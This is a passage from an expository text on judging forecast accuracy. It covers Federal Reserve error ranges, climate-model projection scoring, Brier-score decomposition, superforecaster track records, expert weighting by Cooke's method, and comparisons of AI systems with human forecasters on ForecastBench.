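| Unemployment (%) | 4.3 ± 0.9 (3.4 to 5.2) | 4.3 ± 1.4 (2.9 to 5.7) | 4.2 ± 1.9 (2.3 to 6.1) |
| Inflation (%) | 3.6 ± 1.0 (2.6 to 4.6) | 2.3 ± 1.6 (0.7 to 3.9) | 2.0 ± 1.4 (0.6 to 3.4) |

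The Federal Reserve estimates that each range has about a 70% chance of containing the actual outcome, if uncertainty is similar to that of the past twenty years and the risks are balanced. The ranges are wide compared with the forecast changes reported in the news. In September, for example, officials raised their growth forecast for 2026 by 0.1 percentage points, to 2.3%, but the typical error is 1.7 points.

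The condition about balance matters more for wider ranges. Under a bell curve, a 95% range is 1.96 times as wide, so for unemployment in 2027 it would run from 1.6% to 7.0%. US unemployment has never been as low as 1.6% since monthly records began in 1948, but it has risen above 7% in several recessions. A symmetric range therefore includes very unlikely booms and leaves too little room for slumps.

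The inflation ranges also use errors from forecasts of the consumer price index, although officials project a different measure, the price index for personal consumption expenditures. Most of the forecasts behind the ranges were made by other people, too. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, defend this by arguing that different forecasters have been about equally accurate. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress, published a similar range in February, with about a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 would be between 0.5% and 3.9% (CBO, 2026). This similarity is weak confirmation, because both institutions estimated uncertainty from the history of the same economy.

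Using the spread of opinion among officials instead of past errors would be a mistake. The Federal Reserve notes that its officials' projections differ from each other by much less than past forecasts differed from the outcomes. Forecasters who read the same data can all be wrong at the same time, just as language models can agree on a wrong answer.

### Outcomes that change later

Step 2 requires an outcome, but statistical agencies keep revising economic figures for years. The next table compares the median growth forecasts from September 2020 (Federal Reserve, 2020) with the growth figures in later tables (Federal Reserve, 2024, 2025). A positive error means growth was higher than forecast.

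| Year | Forecast (%) | Growth, 2024 figures (%) | Growth, 2025 figures (%) | Error, 2024 figures | Error, 2025 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −3.7 | −1.1 | −1.0 | +2.6 | +2.7 |
| 2021 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| 2022 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| 2023 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 | +0.6 | +0.7 |

The error in the forecast for 2022 falls outside the current third-year range of ±2.2 points when measured against the 2024 figures, but within it when measured against the 2025 figures. The estimate of growth in 2019 was revised even more, from 2.3% in the 2020 table to 3.2% in the 2024 table. An analyst therefore has to decide which figures to use. Later figures draw on fuller data, but they may also reflect changes of definition that forecasters could not have been trying to predict.

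The four errors average about +0.9 points with the 2025 figures. This average measures bias, the tendency to miss in one direction. Analysts report it separately from the root mean squared error because misses of +2 and −2 average to zero. CBO (2023) uses both measures, among others, to compare its forecasts since 1976 with those of the White House and about 50 private forecasters.

### Energy and population

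The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes an *Annual Energy Outlook* and compares its old outlooks with what happened. Its forecasts of total energy use have usually been much more accurate than its forecasts of prices. Oil and gas prices can double or halve within a few years, while buildings and vehicles last for decades and keep consumption fairly steady.

Forecasts of a total can be accurate on average even when forecasts of its parts are not. In *An evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, Winebrake and Sakva (2006) examined the outlooks' five-year forecasts made between 1982 and 1998. The average error for total consumption was 0.1%, but the forecasts overestimated industry's use by 5.9% on average and underestimated transport's by 4.5%. An error range based on the total would be far too narrow for someone planning oil refineries. Winebrake and Sakva also found no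 sign that forecasts for individual sectors had improved over two decades.

In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) built ranges for each old outlook from the errors of earlier ones, then scored the ranges against later outcomes. Forecasts scored better for being both narrow and accurate. A bell curve fitted to past errors did comparatively well across many quantities, and it beat the high and low scenarios in the outlooks themselves. Those scenarios show what happens if, say, oil is expensive or growth is slow, but the outlooks don't state how likely they are.

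Kaack and colleagues recommend measuring errors in price forecasts on a logarithmic scale, which treats doubling and halving as errors of the same size. If the forecast is 4 dollars and past forecasts have typically been off by a factor of two, the range is 2 to 8 dollars. An error of ±4 dollars would give 0 to 8, and a slightly larger one would include negative prices. The Federal Reserve avoids negative values more crudely, by cutting off its interest-rate range at zero.

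Population forecasts start with an advantage, since most of the people who will be alive in ten years have already been born. In *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a panel of the US National Research Council reviewed past United Nations projections. The average error for a country's population, ignoring direction, was about 5% after five years and 17% after thirty. Errors for the world population were much smaller because countries' errors partly cancelled out. Some of the early error came from wrong estimates of the population at the start of the projection.

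The panel used past errors to put a 95% range of 7.9 to 10.9 billion around the United Nations' projection of 8.9 billion people in 2050. The United Nations' 2024 projection for the same year, 9.7 billion, is inside the range, but 2050 is too far off for this to count as a test. More experience has not always brought smaller errors, as Nico Keilman found in *European Demographic Forecasts Have Not Become More Accurate over the Past 25 Years* (2008).

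### Errors in the model and errors in its assumptions

Many forecasts are conditional. A climate model calculates how much the world will warm if emissions follow a given path, and someone else has to guess the path. When the forecast turns out wrong, the error could come from either the model or the guess.

Let $a$ be the assumed inputs, $A$ the actual ones, $f$ the model and $Y$ the outcome. Running the old model again with the actual inputs separates the two errors:

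$$Y - f(a) = \underbrace{\big(Y - f(A)\big)}_{\text{error of the model}} + \underbrace{\big(f(A) - f(a)\big)}_{\text{effect of the assumptions}}$$

Suppose a model projected 1.2 degrees of warming, and the world warmed by 0.9. Emissions rose less than the model's users had assumed, and with the actual emissions the model gives 0.8 degrees. The model was therefore not quite sensitive enough, although the original projection made it look too sensitive. Of the −0.3 degree error (observed minus projected warming), −0.4 came from the assumed emissions and +0.1 from the model.

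In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues evaluated 17 projections of global average temperature from 14 models published between 1970 and 2007. They scored each projection from its publication until 2017, or until it ended if that was earlier, so the modellers could not have known the temperatures used to score it.

Ten of the 17 projected rates of warming were statistically indistinguishable from the observed rates. Four were too high and three were too low.

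The second comparison divided warming by the change in radiative forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. This ratio tests how strongly a model responds to a given forcing, regardless of the forcing its users assumed. It also avoided the need to rerun the old models, which would have been difficult for most of them. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with the observations.

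The best-known case is the projection James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA published in 1988. Their middle scenario projected about 50% more warming than occurred. It also assumed that methane would increase faster than it did, as would the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer, which governments had only just agreed to restrict. Once Hausfather and colleagues adjusted for the difference in forcing, the model's response was consistent with the observations.

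There is good evidence that these models got the response of global temperature roughly right, but 14 out of 17 is not a success rate for climate models in general. All the projections cover parts of the same few decades on one planet, so a coincidence in that period would make many of them look more accurate at once. Scientists also have to estimate the actual forcing, especially the cooling effect of air pollution, and the uncertainty in that estimate widens the margin within which a model counts as consistent. Some of the improvement from ten to 14 could therefore come from this wider margin. A model that predicts global average temperature correctly can also still be wrong about rainfall in a given region.

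### Who needs which error

A government comparing two carbon taxes cares mostly about the model's error, because it wants to know how temperature responds to emissions. A city that built its sea wall to suit the projection cares about the total error, including any from wrong assumptions about emissions, because all of it affects whether the wall is high enough. Both need to separate the model's error from the error in the emissions assumptions if they want to improve the next forecast. For example, if a projection failed because a treaty cut emissions, better physics would have done little to improve it.

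The EIA's main projection generally assumes that current laws stay the same, so a new law can make it wrong without showing a fault in the model. The Federal Reserve says that its officials' interest-rate figures are judgements of appropriate policy, not forecasts of the most likely outcome, so past forecast errors give only a rough idea of their uncertainty.

Forecasters can abuse the separation to excuse almost any failure. An economist who missed a recession can say the model assumed no banking crisis. But if banking crises are one of the main ways recessions start, that assumption removes most of what the model was supposed to predict. Each assumption that forecasters add after the event reduces the range of failures that could count against the model.

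A fair separation of model error from input error has to use assumptions that the forecaster published in advance and the old version of the model, with only those inputs changed. It must also cover successful forecasts, because errors in the model and its inputs can cancel. For example, a model that responds 25% too weakly to emissions will match the observed warming if its users assume emissions a third too high, because $0.75 \times 1.33 \approx 1$. It also helps to report the total error next to the error that remains after the inputs are corrected, as Hausfather and colleagues did, so that readers can see how much of the improvement depends on the correction.

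### Will future errors resemble past ones?

Every range here rests on the assumption that the next error will come from the same population as the earlier ones. Reifschneider and Tulip dated their first paper 19 November 2007, and an American recession began the following month. In autumn 2007, Federal Reserve officials expected unemployment of just under 5% at the end of 2009, but it averaged 9.9% in the last quarter of that year. That error of about 5 points is more than two and a half times the current margin of ±1.9 points, which has widened because the sample now includes that recession.

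By 2017, Reifschneider and Tulip estimated much more uncertainty about growth, unemployment and interest rates than before the crisis. Their estimates for inflation had changed little, but inflation was the next to depart from its past pattern. In June 2021 officials expected inflation of 2.1% for 2022, and it was nearly 6%.

The record of past errors can also leave out the worst periods, as it did in the pandemic. In December 2019 officials expected 3.5% unemployment at the end of 2020. The rate reached 14.8% in April and averaged 6.8% in the last quarter. The method compares only fourth quarters, so it records an error of 3.3 points and leaves out the April peak. Officials also submitted no projections in March 2020, when forecasting was hardest, so the average error includes nothing from that month.

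Even without breaks, twenty yearly forecasts that look nearly three years ahead cover only about seven separate three-year periods. The forecasts overlap, so one recession can cause large errors in three of them. If errors follow a bell curve, seven independent errors with a root mean square of 1.9 are consistent with a true root mean square anywhere from 1.3 to 3.9. A range of ±1.9 could therefore contain the outcome between 38% and 87% of the time. The inflation row in the table above may show this kind of noise, since its range is narrower for 2028 than for 2027.

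Adding forecasters barely helps when their errors are highly correlated. Six forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, according to the formula for panels of judges.

Single years also have a large influence on the estimated error. One miss of 5 points among 20 forecasts gives a root mean squared error of 1.1 points, even if the other 19 forecasts were exact. If the Federal Reserve keeps its twenty-year window, 2009 will drop out in 2030, and the unemployment range may narrow even if the economy is no easier to predict.

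Forecasters and their models also change. A model may have been revised since an old error, perhaps because of it. The revision might improve the next forecast, or it might only fit the model to the last crisis. Reuters reports that 18 of the Federal Reserve's 19 policymakers, apparently all but the chairman, submitted interest-rate projections in September 2026, and that the Fed is reviewing how it communicates. The errors of earlier committees were therefore made by a somewhat different group from the one now forecasting.

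### Longer records, heavier tails and similar years

A longer record of past forecasts makes the estimate of error steadier but less relevant to the next forecast. The CBO comparison goes back to 1976, so it includes the high inflation and deep recessions of around 1980. Those years add examples of rare events, but the economy then relied more on factories and oil, and the central bank behaved differently.

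Another reply is to replace the bell curve with a distribution that has heavier tails, which gives more very large errors for the same typical size. Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues argued for this in 1994, after finding more extreme errors in old energy projections than a bell curve allows. If Student's $t$ with three degrees of freedom is scaled to have the same root mean square as the bell curve, errors more than three times that size occur 1.4% of the time, against 0.3% for the bell curve. But the range of plus or minus one root mean squared error also contains more of the outcomes, 82% instead of 68%. Checking how often outcomes fall within a 70% range therefore reveals little about the largest errors, and twenty years of data aren't enough to show how heavy the tails are.

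Instead of choosing a curve, the analyst can also rank the past errors by size, as in conformal prediction. With 20 errors, the 15th smallest gives a 70% range and the largest gives a 95% range. This works for any distribution of errors, but it still requires exchangeability, which fails after a break and is doubtful whenever one year's error affects the next.

A forecaster who thinks that today resembles certain past years can give those years more weight. Suppose six of twenty years had high inflation and get a weight of 1, while the others get 0.1. The usual formula, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives an effective sample size of about nine years. The error range then draws more on the relevant years but is estimated less precisely. The forecaster also has to decide what makes two years similar, which is the reference class problem again.

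The Federal Reserve leaves this adjustment to judgement. It asks each official whether uncertainty is higher than, lower than or similar to that of the past twenty years, and publishes the answers below the chart without changing the width of the range. Readers can see when officials think uncertainty is higher than usual, but they have to guess how much wider the range should be.

### Forecasts made after the event

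Waiting for new outcomes is slow, so researchers often test a model on the past. For example, they fit it to data through 2010, use it to predict 2011, and compare the prediction with what happened. This is called a hindcast, or back-test. It can measure hundreds of errors in an afternoon, but they are usually smaller than the errors of real forecasts.

One reason a model can fit past events better than it predicts new ones is tuning. For example, a researcher who knows what happened in 2011 may keep the version of the model that predicts it best. If 1,000 worthless rules each guess ten yes-or-no events at random, about eleven will get at least nine right, and a researcher who reports only the best one will seem to have found a rule that works. Tuning can happen without any intention to cheat, because people abandon models that fail on famous events before they publish anything. Climate modellers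 know the twentieth-century temperature record, so the projections that Hausfather and colleagues scored are stronger evidence than an equally good fit to earlier temperatures.

Leakage, the other main reason, occurs when information from after the forecast date gets into the model's inputs. Revised data are a common source. A back-test that starts in September 2020 and uses today's figures may give the model a figure of about 3.2% for economic growth in 2019, when forecasters at the time had 2.3%. Economists avoid this with archives such as ALFRED, which keeps figures as they stood on earlier dates.

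Language models are especially prone to leakage because their training text includes news reports and history. If someone asks a model trained in 2025 to forecast 2021 growth as if it were September 2020, its training text may contain the actual figure many times. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that a language model could recall exact values of major economic indicators from the period covered by its training data. Telling the model to ignore anything after a certain date did not reliably prevent this.

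Even a modest amount of memorization can noticeably raise a model's back-test score. If a model has memorized the answers to 20% of the questions and gets 60% of the others right, it scores $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 68\%$, but it would score 60% on new questions. A back-test could therefore rank a model with later training data above one that forecasts better.

Testing a model only on events after its training ended removes most of the memorized answers, but information about the outcomes can still reach the model in other ways. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several. If the model can search the web, a page dated before the event may contain later edits, and the search engine may rank old pages by what later turned out to be important.

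The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects questions whose answers are already known, and one of them is whether something will happen before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be known until 2040. A model that uses this pattern can score well without any information about the subject.

Researchers can rule out these leaks by recording a model's forecasts before the events and leaving them unchanged until the outcomes are known. They have to wait for those outcomes, and developers may have replaced the model by then. A back-test is still useful for rejecting a model, since one that fails on past events with these advantages is unlikely to do better on future ones.

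## How far can a forecaster's track record be trusted on new questions?

A forecaster's track record consists of her past forecasts and their scores. People use it to decide how far to trust her next forecast, which will be about a different event. A central bank forecasts the same quantities every year, but a political forecaster may answer questions about elections, wars and oil prices in a single month, so her average score mixes questions that differ in subject and difficulty.

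### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so evaluators need a rule for scoring probabilities. The commonest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast $f$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{BS} = (f - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

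The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes $p$ and states $f$, her expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

and this is smallest when $f = p$. The plain difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper rule. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a score of 0.42 if she said so and 0.30 if she said 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating.

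The logarithmic score, $-\ln$ of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. It differs from the Brier score mainly for forecasts near certainty. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.998) but very different logarithmic scores (4.6 and 6.9).

An average Brier score over $N$ forecasts splits into three parts. Let $n_k$ be the number of times the forecaster stated the probability $f_k$, $\bar o_k$ the share of those events that happened, and $\bar o$ the share of all events that happened. Then

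$$\overline{\text{BS}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - \bar o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k - \bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to 50 events, of which 35 happen, and a 20% chance to another 50, of which 5 happen. Her probabilities are 10 points too high in both groups, so the calibration term is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Overall, 40% of the events happen, so the uncertainty is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. She separates likely events from unlikely ones well. The rates in her two groups are each 30 points from the average, so her resolution is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Her score is $0.01 + 0.24 - 0.09 = 0.16$.

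### Comparing scores on different questions

The uncertainty term depends on the questions, not on the forecaster. Someone who gives a 10% chance of rain every day in a desert where it rains on 2% of days gets an average score of 0.026, even though her forecasts are five times too high. That is much better than the 0.24 a forecaster gets for correctly giving a 40% chance to each of a set of close elections.

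Evaluators can correct for this if they can estimate how hard each question was. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the correction that ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of people and AI systems as forecasters, used until March 2026:

$$\text{adjusted score}_i = \text{BS}_i - \gamma_i + \bar\gamma$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the estimated difficulty of question $i$ and $\bar\gamma$ is an average difficulty. If $\bar\gamma$ is 0.14, a forecaster who scores 0.10 on questions with a difficulty of 0.08 gets an adjusted score of 0.16. Another who scores 0.15 on questions with a difficulty of 0.20 gets 0.09, and so ranks ahead of the first. The correction is only as good as the difficulty estimates, which have to come from other forecasters who answered the same questions or from prices in prediction markets, where people bet on events.

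### How many questions a record needs

Suppose a forecaster says that she is 90% sure of each of her answers, and a sceptic suspects that only 80% of them are right. The sceptic wants a test that rejects a true claim at most 5% of the time and detects the suspected overconfidence 80% of the time. If $p_0$ is the claimed rate and $p_1$ the suspected one, the number of independent questions needed is about

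$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

A sceptic needs about 70 questions to test a forecaster's claim to be right 90% of the time against the possibility that the true rate is 80%. The sceptic would reject the claim if 12 or more answers were wrong. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time would fail this test only 4% of the time, and one who is right 80% of the time would fail it 77% of the time, close to the intended failure rate of 80%.

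Testing someone's forecasts of rare events takes a much longer record, and few people have made enough independent forecasts of disasters. For example, it takes about 800 forecasts to tell a true rate of 2% from a stated 1%, and even then the expected difference is only between about 16 events and about 8.

If the 70 questions cover seven subjects equally, each subject has ten. The sceptic would need four wrong answers in a subject to reject the claim there, since even a forecaster who is right 90% of the time gets three or more wrong in 7% of such tests. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time gets four or more wrong only 12% of the time, so the sceptic would usually miss the overconfidence. Asking 70 questions in every subject would take 490 questions. Without them, the sceptic could fail to notice that a forecaster is right 95% of the time in six subjects but 60% in the seventh, because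 her overall record would still support her claim of 90%.

These numbers also apply only to independent questions. Twenty questions about which states a candidate will win provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than twenty, because a single error in the national polls could make most of the answers wrong.

### Political experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts in the late twentieth century and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The questions were mostly about events one to five years ahead, both inside and outside each expert's field. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) write that the experts did better than chance but struggled to beat people from other fields, and had trouble beating simple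 extrapolation for changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. They reject the summary that pundits predicted no better than a "dart-throwing chimp", which is how the Long Now Foundation, which hosted talks by Tetlock, describes the finding. An expert's credentials were therefore a poor guide to whose forecast was better.

Records of accuracy were more useful. Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project, recruited ordinary citizens for a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) notes that the project won the tournament and picked its small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 people based on their performance. At a Long Now Foundation talk, Tetlock credited the results partly to teamwork and to giving the best forecasters extra weight. His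 group also made its averages more extreme. If many people independently put the chance at about 66%, each for partly different reasons, their combined evidence probably justifies a higher figure.

Forecasters chosen for their good scores have probably also been lucky, so superforecasters should be judged on questions asked after their selection. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant, so the superforecasters' advantage had lasted for years and carried over to new subjects. But the superforecasters scored nearly the same as specialists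 answering questions in their own fields. Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but didn't clearly beat continuing the trend.

### From near questions to distant ones

Tetlock also asked a few experts in 1988 and 1997 to forecast events up to 25 years ahead, and the last outcomes were known by 2022. He asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. The table gives Tetlock and colleagues' results, averaged over forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years.

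| | Brier score | Calibration | Uncertainty | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.078 | 0.046 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.076 | 0.023 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.033 |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.038 |

The nuclear specialists' resolution shows that they were better at telling which countries would get the bomb. The border specialists had no such advantage. Their raw scores were nearly three times worse than the nuclear specialists', but 0.050 of the 0.063 gap is uncertainty, which comes from the questions rather than the forecasters.

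This is limited evidence that skill can last for 25 years in one subject, because only 15 people counted as nuclear specialists and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues call their questions a "deliberately biased sample", chosen from slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of being right.

Forecasts of nuclear war made in 1997 show how much a track record can depend on a single event. Nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No war came, and over the 10- and 25-year forecasts the specialists had the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. For such events Tetlock and colleagues prefer the logarithmic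 score, which penalizes forecasters much more for giving a tiny probability to something that happens. The main difficulty remains that a record with no catastrophes can't show whether a forecaster was right to think them unlikely or underestimated the risk. The two groups gave almost the same probabilities for longer periods (29% and 30% for the next 50 years, and 40% and 42% for the next 100), so preferring the group with the better record would hardly change the estimate.

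Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast both near events and the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute compared their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their beliefs about the distant risks. All the correlations were close to zero. The accurate forecasters disagreed about catastrophe much as the inaccurate ones did, so giving the accurate forecasters more weight would not settle the disagreement.

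Nobody yet knows which of the distant forecasts are right, so the weak correlation doesn't show that skill is useless for distant questions. A weak correlation was also likely because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If half the variation in the scores is luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.2. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

### Forecasts of AI progress

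Four of the tournament's resolved questions were about what AI systems would achieve. Three were about scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about the year in which an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned in 2022 to the outcomes that occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

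| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four. The outcomes were linked, because a general improvement in language models makes all four more likely. Had they been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. However closely the outcomes were linked, that chance could not exceed 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave the least likely one. Their 2022 forecasts therefore very probably underestimated the pace of AI progress, although the four errors may count as only one independent mistake.

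An analyst should expect that group's other forecasts from 2022 about similar benchmarks to be too low as well. The errors don't justify raising every forecast of new technology, because the same people expected climate technology to progress faster than it did. The superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

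It is also unclear how large the correction should be for a different kind of question about AI. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The errors on benchmarks are a reason to raise the 1%, but they can't determine whether it should be 3% or 30%, because that also depends on what Bostrom would count as general intelligence. Adding the old error to a new forecast from the same people could also overcorrect, because they have seen the results since 2022 and may have already adjusted their views.

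### Cooke's method

Engineers and public-health agencies often need experts' estimates of quantities that nobody can measure, so there is no track record for the quantity itself. Roger Cooke's method, the Classical Model, gives the experts a short test instead. Colson and Cooke describe it roughly as follows:

1. Ask each expert about ten or so quantities from the field that the expert doesn't know but the analyst does, or soon will. For each quantity, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
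2. Calculate how probable the expert's misses would be if the stated ranges were accurate. This is the expert's statistical accuracy.
3. Measure how narrow the ranges are, because an expert can avoid misses by giving very wide ones. This is the expert's informativeness.
4. Multiply the two to get the expert's weight, and give no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off.
5. Use the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the quantities that the agency wants to know.

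An expert whose 90% ranges miss on three of ten questions might be unlucky, since accurate ranges would have a 7% chance of missing at least three. Accurate ranges would miss seven or more only about once in 110,000 such tests, so an expert with seven misses would get practically no weight.

The last step averages whole distributions because averaging the ends of ranges can give absurd results. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to 200, even with equal weights.

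About three quarters of the 530 experts in 49 studies failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level. Cooke and colleagues weighted the experts in each study by their performance on 80% of the test questions, then scored the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less statistically accurate (0.43 on average against 0.54) but gave much narrower ranges.

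Cooke devised the method and took part in both evaluations, so independent tests would be valuable. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, eight received weight in at least one split of the questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation therefore supports the general method and not any particular set of weights.

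They also tested whether the differences between experts were just noise by shuffling the answers among the experts 1,000 times in each study. If the experts were equally good, the real panel's average accuracy should have been above 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. Experts who did well on some test questions therefore tended to do well on others.

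It is harder to establish whether experts who do well on test questions also do well on the target questions, the ones agencies need answered. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, write that test questions must represent the target questions, and that little is known about how to write good test questions. The beef experts, for example, were helping to estimate how people catch food-borne illnesses. Someone who knows the inspection statistics may do well on the test without knowing much about how many illnesses come from beef and how many from lettuce. Cooke and colleagues concede that their cross-validation results might not extend to the target questions if the differences between experts came from circumstances peculiar to the test. Outcomes for the target questions would settle this, but agencies use the method because they can't get those outcomes.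 The test is still useful for excluding experts whose ranges are far too narrow, since it would be optimistic to expect better ranges from them on harder questions.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions, so they can build a track record much faster than a person. Scoring them on events that have not happened yet removes the main source of leakage in back-tests. ForecastBench does this every two weeks. It uses "market" questions, taken from prediction markets, and "dataset" questions, generated from databases of share prices, economic figures and armed conflicts, according to the research organization Epoch AI.

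When *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the test, language models trailed the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports that the superforecasters still led in autumn 2025, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives 0.101 for the best model at that time, GPT-4.5, and reports that the median member of the public had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year. It also reports that in tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, AI systems were close to the combined forecast of the site's users but behind professional forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has since concluded that several systems have probably caught up with the superforecasters.

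Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It argues that the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while the AI systems are answering different ones, so the comparison depends on how scores are adjusted for question difficulty. It also points to another ForecastBench leaderboard on which the superforecasters still come first. On its market questions, they lead 80.3 to 75.8 on an index of $100(1-\sqrt{\text{BS}})$, which corresponds to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059.

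The company has an interest in the result, but its objection about the questions is sound. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's code, found that the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions together count as much as their 521 dataset questions. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over 57 has a standard error of 0.02. Market questions make up half of the overall score, so they alone add an uncertainty of 0.01 to it, which is half of the superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5.

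Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster's worry that, with so many AI systems entered, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. If 20 equally good systems had scores with independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.01, the top scorer would typically look about 0.019 better than it was. Retesting the top scorer on new questions would remove this advantage from luck. Asking superforecasters the same new questions at the same time would also avoid the need to adjust for question difficulty, though it would cost more.

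### Which questions and forecasters remain

The choice of questions affects which forecasters score well. Participants quoted by Good Judgment complained that many ForecastBench questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data may help more than judgement. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes an AI system as indistinguishable from superforecasters, left weather and sport out of one of its test sets and kept 322 questions, mostly on politics, economics and technology. Either choice is defensible, but a score on one set of questions doesn't apply to the other.

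Many forecasts are never scored. The foundation Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts were often too vague to judge, or depended on figures that were no longer published. If forecasters are vaguer when they are less sure, the forecasts that can be scored will make them look more accurate than they are.

Questions with distant deadlines distort the record in another way because, as in back-tests, only a "yes" can be known early. Suppose forecasters correctly give a 30% chance to each of 100 events happening by 2030. Halfway to the deadline, perhaps 15 have happened and the other 85 questions are still open. An evaluator who scores only the resolved questions will find that every event happened and conclude that the forecasters' probabilities were far too low. The question about the Olympiad gold medal could likewise resolve by 2025 only if AI systems succeeded. It is therefore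 weaker evidence of a general underestimate than a benchmark score measured on a date fixed in advance.

Forecasters also quit, and those who do badly have more reason to. Suppose 1,000 people of equal skill, each with a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, answer 50 questions a year, and each year the half with the worse results that year quits. After three years, 125 people remain, and they have answered about 75% of their questions correctly. In the fourth year they will get about 70% right, as would those who quit.

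## How are models judged when the outcomes come too late?

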